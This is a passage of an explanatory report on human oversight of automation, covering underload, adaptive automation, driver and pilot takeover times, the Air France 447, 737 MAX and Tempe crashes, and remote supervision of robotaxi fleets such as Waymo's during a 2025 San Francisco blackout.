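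Half of the bags contained weapons, far more than at an airport, and professional screeners are more practiced than the participants were. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how many weapons airport screeners would miss, but it shows that giving rushed people a fairly accurate aid isn't enough to make them more accurate.

### Too little to do

Higher degrees of automation can also leave people with too little work to keep their attention on the task, a condition called underload. It shares some causes with the vigilance decrement, but a person can be underloaded from the first minute of a shift. Researchers have proposed that people's capacity for attention shrinks to fit an easy task, leaving them with less available if they suddenly have to take over. People may also stop looking, as Jerison and Pickett suggested of those keeping watch.

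*Operators' Load Monitoring and Management* (Kale, Rohács and Rohács, 2020) describes the work of pilots and controllers as moving from active control to passive monitoring, while their workload swings between too low and too high. An average workload score would not show these swings.

The evidence that automation causes underload is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies of partly automated cars found an unsuitable level of workload, while others found about the same level as in manual driving. Drivers who appear inactive may still be working quite hard because they have to watch the road in case the automation makes a mistake.

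Griffiths and colleagues' findings also fit poorly with the idea that underload, or too little work, is the main reason for poor recovery. Students missed more conflicts when their workload was high than when it was low, even with the higher degree of automation. However, all the students had to keep accepting and handing off aircraft, so they may never have been bored enough for underload to matter.

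### Automation that adjusts its help

No fixed level of automation will always suit people who can have too much or too little to do within the same hour. Adaptive automation changes how much it does as the person's condition or the task changes. It might take over some tasks when a controller is overloaded and give them back during a quiet period to keep the controller involved.

An adaptive system needs a trigger for changing how much it automates. *Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) lists several: events, measured performance, physiological signals, models of the operator, and combinations of these. Griffiths and colleagues add the operator's own ratings.

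| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The computer takes over routine messages when an engine fails | Simple, and people can learn to expect it | Treats a crew who are coping like one who are not |
| Performance | Help arrives after a controller misses two calls | Responds to an actual problem | Waits until performance has already fallen |
| Physiology | The car steers when the driver looks away | Works continuously and may give early warning | A signal can have several causes |
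| Self-report | A controller rates their fatigue every few minutes | Asks directly about the person's condition | Interrupts the work, and people may misjudge themselves |

Performance is also hard to assess once the automation is doing the task, because a computer can't measure a driver's steering while the driver isn't steering. But it can measure eye movements and heart rate all the time. Kale and colleagues tested cameras, eye trackers and skin sensors in simulators for pilots and controllers, to track workload as it changed.

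A sensor that is usually right can still be a poor trigger if overload is rare. Suppose a controller is overloaded for 50 minutes out of 1,000. A sensor detects 80 percent of those minutes but also gives a false signal in 10 percent of the others. It will signal correctly in 40 minutes and falsely in 95. About 70 percent of the signals would be false, and each one could change the controller's job for no reason.

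Self-report avoids having to guess an operator's state from their heartbeat, but the failed replication by Griffiths and colleagues is a reason for caution about relying on it. A designer who relied on the 2022 results would have treated rising trust as a danger and ignored rising workload, while the 2025 results would have led them to do almost the opposite.

### Changing a CD while driving

The direction of the switch matters as much as the trigger. A car that detects a distracted driver could take over the steering to stay in its lane, or hand the steering back to make the driver pay attention. Cabrall and colleagues tested both approaches and note that several manufacturers of partly automated cars had adopted the second.

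Thirty-one people drove a simulated car at a constant 70 kilometers per hour. Six times during each drive, a beep told them to change a CD in a player beside the steering wheel. An eye tracker treated 1.5 seconds of looking away from the screen as distraction. In the "backup" condition, people steered by hand until they looked away, and then the computer took over. In the "forced" condition, the computer steered until they looked away, and then switched itself off. The figures are medians:

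| | Always by hand | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the drive with automated steering | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from the center of the lane | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Largest distance from the center of the lane | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload, out of 100 | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |

Forced manual driving had the smallest average error but the largest peak error, with the car's center 3.14 meters from the middle of the lane. The lane was 5 meters wide, so the car was mostly outside it. The largest errors under forced manual driving were not significantly different from those of driving by hand throughout, but they were clearly worse than those with the backup. The threat of losing the automation also did not keep people's eyes on the road. They seemed to look away slightly more than when they always steered manually.

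The timing explains much of this. The forced system handed over the steering because the driver was looking elsewhere and had one hand in a stack of CDs. A warning bar changed color three-quarters of a second beforehand, but it was on the screen the driver had stopped watching. If the steering wheel was also off center at that moment, the car swerved when control returned. A better wheel would have reduced the errors, but the handover would still have come at a bad time.

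Twenty-two of the 31 drivers preferred the backup, but the test conditions favored it because the automated steering never failed and there was no traffic. Drivers with the backup also looked away more and scored better on the CD task, so they had begun to rely on it. On a real road, where the system might miss a lane marking, that reliance could cancel some of the benefit, because drivers might not be watching when the automation took over.

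### How a switch adds work

When adaptive automation changes what it is doing, the person has to notice the change, find out which tasks are now theirs, and check what the computer has already done. If this happens when the person is already busy, it adds to their workload, as other forms of clumsy automation do.

A hypothetical controller has 50 seconds of work in every minute of a three-minute rush, a time ratio of 0.83. Extra automation would save 15 seconds of work per minute, but understanding the switch takes 20 seconds. If the switch comes at the start of the rush, the controller has 150 + 20 − 45 = 125 seconds of work in 180 seconds, and the ratio falls to 0.69. If it comes with one minute left, the controller has 50 + 20 − 15 = 55 seconds of work in 60, and the ratio rises to 0.92, so the automation adds to the time pressure. Automation that switches on only after the controller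 makes mistakes is likely to come too late for the same reason.

Kirlik's pilot could avoid a bad trade-off of this kind by leaving the aid off. An operator whose system turns automation on and off by itself cannot do this unless the system asks for approval first, and responding is an extra task. Three drivers in the CD experiment said they would have preferred to switch control themselves.

A system can also switch too often. If it takes over whenever workload rises, the workload will fall, and the system may then hand the work back and start the cycle again. Cabrall and colleagues guarded against this by setting different thresholds for taking over and handing back. The backup took over the steering after the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and returned it only after the driver had looked at the screen for 4.5 seconds. The longer interval also gave drivers some time to see where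 they were on the road.

Even when a trigger is well timed, it may be unclear whether to add automation or remove it. In the air traffic experiment, high workload predicted missed conflicts, but the students with more automation were slower to recover when it failed. Automating more could therefore relieve an overloaded controller while making the next failure harder to handle. Switching the automation off for part of a session may not solve this, because it did little for people's awareness in Kaber's experiment.

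One way to avoid the problem is to keep the degree of automation fixed and change other parts of the job. Griffiths and colleagues mention rescheduling tasks and presenting information differently as alternatives to moving control between person and computer. An overloaded controller could keep looking for conflicts while the system held back routine messages or sent some of the incoming aircraft to a colleague who had time to spare. The controller would have less to do but would still make the decisions that keep them ready to take over. Nobody has yet compared this approach with changing the degree of automation.

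## Taking over an aircraft or a car within seconds, 2009 to 2026

When an automated car sounds an alarm, all three limits apply to the driver at once. There is little time, the workload jumps from almost nothing to a great deal, and the driver may not know what is happening outside. Unlike an overloaded air traffic controller, who can pass some aircraft to a colleague, the driver has to deal with the road alone.

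### The steps of a takeover

A takeover has six steps. The person notices that something has changed, looks at the right things, grasps the situation, decides what to do, acts, and stabilizes the vehicle. Suppose a car is driving itself at 120 km/h while the driver reads something on a phone. A stationary car blocks the lane ahead, and an alarm sounds. The times below are invented.

| Step | What the driver does | Finished, in seconds after the alarm |
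|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears the alarm | 0.5 |
| Look | Raises their eyes to the road | 1.2 |
| Grasp | Sees that the car ahead is stationary, then checks whether the next lane is clear | 4.0 |
| Decide | Chooses to change lanes | 4.5 |
| Act | Steers around the stationary car | 6.5 |
| Stabilize | Stops swaying and settles at the speed of the traffic | 20 |

If the alarm sounds 7 seconds before the car would hit the obstacle, the time ratio is 6.5 ÷ 7, or 0.93. If it sounds 5 seconds before, the ratio is 1.3 and the driver has to skip a step. The easiest one to skip is checking the next lane, which takes 1.5 seconds here. The driver then has just enough time to avoid the obstacle, but steers into a lane that may be occupied.

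In this example, the driver could have their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, before knowing what the alarm is about. Many experiments count that moment, or the first movement of the wheel or a pedal, as the end of the takeover because a simulator can record it easily. But people can grab a wheel by reflex. Their next actions, such as checking the mirrors, choosing a sensible response and steering smoothly, are a better test of whether they understand the situation.

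### Air France 447

On the night of May 31, 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris. Less than four hours later, it was flying on autopilot through cloud over the Atlantic, with two copilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the next four and a half minutes from the flight recorders. This timeline comes from BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012):

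| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and raises the nose |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 0:31 | The airspeed on the left display becomes correct again |
| 0:46 | A continuous stall warning begins, and the pilot flying keeps raising the nose |
| 1:32 | The other copilot takes the controls, and the pilot flying takes them back almost at once |
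| 1:37 | The captain returns, and within seconds the stall warning stops |
| 1:57 | The pilot flying says "I have no more displays" |
| 4:23 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

All 228 people on board died. The aircraft had stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall.

The pilot flying took the controls as soon as the autopilot disconnected, which was a very fast takeover judged by the first control input. But the pilot's inputs raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. According to the BEA, the flight control computers would have kept the aircraft practically level without any nose-up or nose-down input. It would have been safer to make only the moderate corrections needed to keep the wings level.

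The crew noticed a problem immediately but never grasped what it was. The cockpit made this harder in several ways:

- **No message identified the fault.** The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but not that the airspeed readings were unreliable. It gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger.
- **The guidance bars returned at a bad moment.** These bars on the attitude display show a pilot which way to steer. They reappeared shortly before the continuous stall warning and called for a slightly higher nose.
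- **Another alarm filled the cockpit.** An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. Neither copilot ever mentioned the stall warning.

The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have feared going too fast, and responded to two opposite problems at once. The pilot reduced thrust and raised the nose, which would slow an aircraft that was too fast, but also applied full thrust, which is a response to a stall.

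The stall warning then became misleading. It stopped when the airspeed measurements became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the measurements became valid and the warning started again.

The captain returned to find the aircraft falling rapidly and two colleagues who could not explain why. Diagnosing the problem would have required asking what had happened, but there was no time. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early so that they would not start a shift knowing so little.

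The BEA found similar confusion among other crews when it studied earlier airspeed failures in cruise. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant, and none carried out the emergency maneuver for unreliable airspeed. Those flights did not crash, so confusion alone does not explain the accident. The large, repeated nose-up inputs made the difference, and the BEA could offer only possible reasons for them, including stress and an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud.

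Both copilots had practiced for unreliable airspeed in a simulator some months before. In that exercise the readings disagreed, but there was no long series of messages like the one they met over the Atlantic. Their stall training had been at low altitude, and they had been expecting the warning. They had not practiced working out which fault they had before responding to it.

### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

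Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX relied on pilots recognizing and responding to a fault within seconds. The aircraft had a new automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

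An international panel of regulators and NASA staff, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), examined how the FAA had approved this design. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) sets out the assumption about time:

1 second to recognize the fault + 3 seconds to react = 4 seconds

MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move only about 1.1 degrees before the pilot responded. A pilot could easily overcome that.

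The three seconds came from flight-test guidance that test pilots should wait that long after recognizing a fault before correcting it. The panel found that manufacturers seemed to be using the same figures to predict what airline pilots would do. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot isn't expecting one. The panel could find no studies supporting the figures, and traced the three-second assumption back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. A NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for faults the pilots expected.

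According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, Boeing tested how pilots responded in a simulator when the stabilizer moved as MCAS would move it. But Boeing did not simulate the failed sensor that could cause this movement, so the pilots did not experience the failure's other effects.

On three flights, a false sensor reading set off MCAS. It also triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

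| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Reversed several movements, noticed the pattern and switched off the electric trim that moves the stabilizer | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | Reversed more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not the last few completely | Crashed, killing 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 | Partly reversed the first movement and fully reversed the second, then apparently switched off the electric trim and later switched it on again | Crashed, killing 157 |

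On the Ethiopian flight, the first stabilizer movement lasted 9 seconds, and the captain began to reverse it about 3 seconds after it ended. That was about 12 seconds after the movement started, three times the assumed response time. At the rate used in certification, the stabilizer would have moved about 2.4 degrees by then.

Besides reacting quickly, pilots had to work out the cause. The crew of Lion Air 610 reversed the movement repeatedly, as Boeing had assumed pilots would, but each time they acted without understanding the cause, and MCAS started again. The remedy was to turn off the electric trim with two cutoff switches, as the crew of the previous flight had done. That crew switched the trim back on once, saw the problem return almost immediately, and switched it off again. This was in effect a test, and they had enough height and control to survive it.

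After the Lion Air crash, the FAA required the flight manual to describe the repeated stabilizer movements and tell pilots to leave the electric trim switched off for the rest of the flight. It was important to switch it off early. On the Ethiopian flight, the crew apparently switched off the electric trim while the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, and had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Half a minute before impact, they apparently switched the trim back on and made two brief corrections. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

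The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. It did not argue that pilots should simply react faster. Of its seven recommendations to the FAA, the central ones were to:

- make manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could produce when they assume that a pilot will respond correctly
- develop tested methods for checking those assumptions
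- set standards for systems that show pilots which action comes first when there are several alerts.

The NTSB compared the accidents with Air France 447. After that crash, the BEA asked European regulators to study a specific warning for that kind of fault. The NTSB notes that the response was only "partially adequate".

The JATR panel recommended basing response times on scientific studies that take surprise into account. Test pilots would then wait the full response time that researchers had found for each fault. The panel also wanted designers to remove or reduce hazards through design first, and to depend on pilots as little as possible.

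### What changed after the crashes

Before clearing the MAX to fly again in November 2020, the FAA identified the use of a single sensor, the repeated MCAS commands and the amount of stabilizer movement as separate safety issues. In the revised design, MCAS compares two sensors and does not act if they disagree substantially. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the stabilizer so far that a pilot could not hold the aircraft level with the control column. These changes reduce what the pilot has to do in the first seconds, so they would help even if a crew took 12 seconds, or never worked out the cause.

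Changes to the alerts have taken longer. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA approved the largest version of the aircraft in October 2026 with an improved system for measuring the wing's angle to the air. The required improvements also include a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, which sounded or shook the control column throughout the flights in 2018 and 2019. Other newly certificated 737s must have the improvements from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft must have them by October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash.

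Industry has also worked on the assumptions about pilots. *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*, a page from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, lists 15 recommendations on matters such as pilot response time. In December 2024 the group published a method for predicting crew errors, and a year later it published guidance on choosing representative pilots for tests. Representative pilots should give more realistic results than specialists, but volunteers still know that something will probably go wrong during a test.

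### How quickly drivers respond

A driver generally has less time than a pilot to take over, and much less training. With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. With conditional automation, often called Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car asks them to take over.

In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published an early test of how much warning drivers need. Drivers in a simulator did a task on a screen while the car drove itself at 120 km/h toward a blocked lane. An alarm sounded either 5 or 7 seconds before they would reach the blockage, when it was about 167 or 233 meters away. Those with 5 seconds decided and reacted sooner, but their takeovers were generally worse. They checked the surrounding traffic less and relied more on braking.

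A faster response therefore indicated a more dangerous situation, not a better driver or alarm. A manufacturer that judged warnings only by reaction time would prefer the 5-second warning.

The largest collection of such results is a 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, which covered 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for different groups of drivers ranged from less than 1 second to almost 20. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the warning used sound or vibration and not just a visual signal. They were slower when they had been looking at another task, and slower still when they were holding a device.

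Low average takeover times may be misleading because drivers get faster with practice, and a volunteer's third takeover in an hour is a poor model of a commuter's first in six months. Drivers in less urgent situations may also choose to take longer, which makes it hard to say how much time they *need*.

### Control after the first response

The quality of control can differ even when response times don't. *Analyzing the Influencing Factors and Workload Variation of Takeover Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Zeeb in which reading a newspaper or watching a video had no significant effect on drivers' reaction time. But those drivers strayed slightly farther from their lane position, by 8 to 9 centimeters, than drivers who had no other task.

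Regaining smooth control takes longer still. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering after taking over.

Zhang and colleagues at Wuhan University of Technology tested 37 drivers in a simulator. Each made 16 takeovers at 90 km/h, with a time budget of either 7 or 3 seconds. Before the alarm, drivers watched the road, chatted, texted or looked for mistakes in a text. They then had to either avoid an obstacle or just stay in their lane.

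The drivers rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index higher for obstacles than for lane-keeping. Ratings were highest when they looked for mistakes and lowest when they watched the road. Rated workload did not differ significantly between the two time budgets, even though a car at 90 km/h travels only 75 meters in 3 seconds.

The researchers also measured the drivers' pupils, which tend to widen when people work harder, and found that they were wider with the 7-second budget. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers used the extra time to study the road, which is more work but probably safer. If so, a low workload in the first seconds of a takeover can mean that the driver skipped the grasp step.

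However, pupil size and the ratings gave roughly opposite results for the earlier tasks. Pupils were wider among drivers who had been chatting or watching the road than among those who had been reading or texting. Pupils also respond to brightness. The researchers assumed that the indoor lighting was constant, but looking at a bright screen instead of the simulated road could have changed pupil size without any change in workload. The finding about time budgets is plausible but needs support from a measure such as mirror checks.

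### The slowest drivers

A warning that gives the average driver enough time can be too short for many others. In a 2017 experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and almost 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. Some of the slower drivers may have seen no reason to hurry, so their times don't show how quickly they could have taken over. Even so, the wide range shows that the average is a poor guide to the slowest responses.

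The 2019 meta-analysis found that when average takeover times were longer, individual times also varied more. The following illustration assumes that the standard deviation is half the average, and that times follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are much slower than the rest:

| Average takeover time | Slower than 7 seconds | Slower than 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2.1% | 0.3% |
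| 5 seconds | 17% | 4.4% |

If the average takeover time rises by two seconds, about 15 times as many drivers need more than ten seconds. If a million cars each issue one takeover request a week and only 0.3 percent of responses are late, there are still 3,000 late responses a week. Experiments with a few dozen people can't measure such rare delays well, and they usually exclude drivers who are drunk, ill or asleep.

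### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene if necessary.

US investigators established the sequence from the car's data and a camera facing the operator:

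| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg but doesn't recognize her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 | It identifies an imminent collision and begins a built-in one-second delay before responding |
| About 1 | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the wheel |

The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to respond usefully, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The only useful warning was the sight of Herzberg in the road, but the operator had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show.

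By a rough calculation, an operator who saw Herzberg three seconds before impact could just have stopped in time. The car was traveling at about 44 miles per hour, or 20 meters per second. If the operator took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard, the car would have needed about 57 meters to stop, a distance it covered in 2.9 seconds at that speed. One second before impact, even an excellent driver could not have stopped. The investigators also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

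The camera showed that the operator had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, so the failure began long before the last second. This differs from Mackworth's vigilance decrement, in which people grow worse at spotting faint signals, because the operator was watching something else. But both happened during a long watch with little to report, and it is hard to resist looking at a phone in a job like that.

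The investigators blamed the operator's distraction and Uber's poor supervision of its operators. The company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it rarely checked the recordings. It had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and designed the one-second delay to avoid unnecessary hard braking. In effect, Uber relied on the operator alone for emergency braking but gave that person little to do for most of the shift.

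### Ten seconds under the UN rule

UN Regulation No. 157, the main international rule on conditional automation, gives drivers more time to take over than most of the experiments did. It covers automated lane keeping and took effect in January 2021. It initially allowed cars to drive themselves at up to 60 km/h on motorway-type roads, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from 2023.

When the driver has to take over, the car issues a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the car must start stopping itself, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. In ten seconds, the car travels about 167 meters at 60 km/h, or 361 meters at 130 km/h. After a severe failure, it may start stopping immediately.

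Ten seconds would be inadequate as the only protection. It is more than three times the average takeover time in the 2019 meta-analysis, but it would have been too short for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, and it is much shorter than the 35 to 40 seconds that Merat's drivers needed to steer smoothly.

The car has to keep driving during the demand, and if the driver has not taken over after ten seconds, it has to slow down under control. If another vehicle suddenly cuts in, the rule requires the automated system to brake or swerve. The rule thus does not rely on the driver in the situations that leave the least time to react, much as Bainbridge recommended for failures that leave only seconds.

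When a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand, the regulation also requires the system to confirm that the driver is attentive, for instance from the direction of their gaze, before it hands over control. A camera can show where the driver is looking, but it can't easily show whether they understand the situation. A driver who steers or brakes firmly enough can still override the system.

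UN regulators have been preparing a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which they planned to adopt in 2026. It relies more on a safety case, in which the manufacturer must argue from evidence that its system is safe. This could be an improvement if manufacturers must justify their takeover times for slow drivers as well as average ones, but it could also repeat the 737 MAX problem if regulators accept assumptions that nobody has tested under realistic conditions.

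### What drivers can buy

Few conditionally automated (Level 3) cars have reached private buyers. Honda leased about 100 in Japan from 2021, Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024. In January 2026, the press reported that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class. China approved two Level 3 models in December 2025, but only for trials by designated operators on set roads. It is unclear how many Level 3 cars a private customer can still order new in late 2026.

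Most of the next systems are still only planned. General Motors intends to introduce its "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in Hefei, China, and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

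Hands-free driving that still requires the driver's full attention is spreading. Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, describes a system, due in Germany at the end of 2026, that drives at up to 130 km/h on motorways. Mercedes says drivers must always be ready to take over.

A system of this kind can require more of its driver than a Level 3 car does. The driver is not guaranteed ten seconds to take over, because the first sign of trouble may be something on the road that the car has failed to detect. At 130 km/h, a driver who looks away for two seconds travels 72 meters. The driver's job is similar to that of the operator in Tempe, although modern cars usually have cameras that detect when the driver looks away, and their automatic emergency braking stays on.

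### Stopping without the driver

If some drivers will always respond late or not at all, the car needs to be able to stop safely without them. An automatic stop protects a sleeping driver as well as an alert one, and it doesn't depend on average response times measured in a simulator. It also gives a willing driver time to look around before taking over.

Some small aircraft can now land themselves. Regulators first certified Garmin's Autoland system in 2020. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button, or it can activate by itself. It then chooses an airport, flies there and lands. In December 2025 it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after the aircraft lost cabin pressure.

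Stopping doesn't necessarily make a car safe, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle for everyone behind it, like the one in Gold's experiment. Braking from 130 km/h at 4 meters per second squared, the gentlest rate that would usually count as firm braking, takes 9 seconds and 163 meters, so following drivers have some warning. A hard shoulder would be a better place to stop, but the car may have to cross other lanes to reach it, using the sensors that may be why it has to stop.

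Automatic fallback also depends on an accurate picture of the situation, just as a person does. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi's software then misclassified the collision, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but here staying still was safest.

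Some driverless services can ask a remote worker for help in such cases, but that worker would also have to look at the scene and understand it before moving the car.

A driver in the seat can also interfere with a stop that is going well. Someone who wakes up as the car slows may grab the wheel and swerve, much as the pilot flying Air France 447 raised the nose of an aircraft that would have stayed nearly level without his input. The car can reduce this risk by checking that the driver is attentive before handing back control. But if it ignores the driver for too long, it may block a correction from a driver who has rightly seen that the car is about to stop in the wrong place.

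## Supervising vehicle fleets and AI systems up to 2026

A company saves little labor if every driverless car needs its own remote worker, so each worker usually serves many cars. Programmers have begun to supervise AI systems in a similar way, letting them work alone and stepping in when needed. In both cases, one person has time for only so many machines or decisions, and beyond that some wait too long or get a careless answer.

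### How many machines one person can supervise

The basic estimate comes from research on ground robots:

machines per person = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

If each machine runs well for 10 minutes before it needs 2 minutes of help, a person can help five others while the first one runs. The estimate is therefore 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 machines per person.

Six machines that each need 2 minutes of an operator's help in every 12 will fill all 12 minutes, a time ratio of 1, and leave no slack. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. At that limit, the same person could supervise only four machines.

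Cummings and Mitchell also objected that the estimate ignores the time machines spend waiting. A machine may wait in a queue while the person helps another one. It may also wait because the person has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that it needs help. Their revision adds both delays to the divisor:

machines per person = time left alone ÷ (intervention time + waiting time) + 1

If each machine waits 1 minute in a queue and 2 minutes unnoticed, the 3 minutes of delay reduce the estimate to 10 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1 = 3 machines. The person also needs time to recall what a machine was doing. Cummings and Mitchell include this in the intervention time because they could not measure it separately.

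They tested the revision on 12 people, most with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defenses. The drones flew themselves, but people had to change the plan when targets or threats changed. Four versions of the schedule display gave different amounts of help, and three people used each version.

Unnoticed problems caused 63 percent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Including the delays reduced the estimated number of drones per person by 36 percent with the most automated version and by up to 67 percent with the others.

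One of the more helpful-looking versions highlighted busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead and suggested schedule changes to relieve them. It worked badly because people became so absorbed in fixing future problems that they missed current ones.

Three people per version is too few to rank the displays with confidence. The researchers also measured lost awareness indirectly, by counting any time when a drone needed attention and the person was doing nothing else, which could include time spent thinking.

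Cummings and Mitchell meant their formula to give an upper limit, and that limit applies only near the conditions in which the delays were measured. Queues grow with the number of machines, so a delay measured with four drones would be too short for twelve. The 2025 dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* argues that existing models are often inaccurate and too optimistic. One reason it gives is that how long a machine is left alone depends on both what it can do and when the person chooses to look at it.

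### When requests arrive together

Even a correct average workload can be misleading, because the same average can produce different waiting times. If the six machines in the first example need help at evenly spaced times, none of them has to wait. If all six need help at once, the second waits 2 minutes, the third 4 and the last 10.

The formulas assume that a problem with one machine doesn't make a problem with another more likely. That is reasonable for a flat tire or a failed sensor. But a storm, a software fault or a blocked road can affect many vehicles at once, and may also make each one need help more often.

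In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), people remotely helped automated vehicles past road works, and the average time that a request waited rose with the number of requests. Waits were shortest when the person planned a path for the vehicle and longest when they guided its trajectory more directly. In a laboratory study, *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), an extra mental task did not slow people's first reaction to a request but did make them take longer to resolve it, a delay that a company would miss if it measured only how quickly its staff opened requests.

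A low workload doesn't guarantee awareness either. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) tested pilots who supervised delivery drones for the company Wing. Their estimated workload never reached overload and occasionally fell into the underload range. Their awareness was generally very good, but it dropped during a double encounter with other aircraft and during a weather event. However, briefings before the sessions influenced the weather result.

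### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, depends on remote assistants who respond to requests from its cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, although not every vehicle is on the road at once.

The assistants don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends them a specific question, and its software can accept or reject the answer. This removes most of the monitoring that Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators had to do, but it means that an assistant may see a situation for the first time when the question arrives. The arrangement also relies on the software to detect when the car needs help.

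With no delays, the basic formula allows 43 vehicles per person only if each vehicle can run unattended for 42 times as long as it takes to answer a request. If answering takes 30 seconds, each vehicle could request help at most about once every 21 minutes. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the real figures meet this condition. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies it questioned, including Waymo, refused to say how often their assistants intervene.

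On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to California's public utilities regulator, and the city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

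| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Some signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble for several hours |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation climb well above normal, and answers take longer |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo then blocks; it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew and are still on hold ten minutes later |
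| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of its reports about stopped cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car was recorded as unable to proceed without outside help. Over 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car in the rest. A summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, apparently counting stops as cars.

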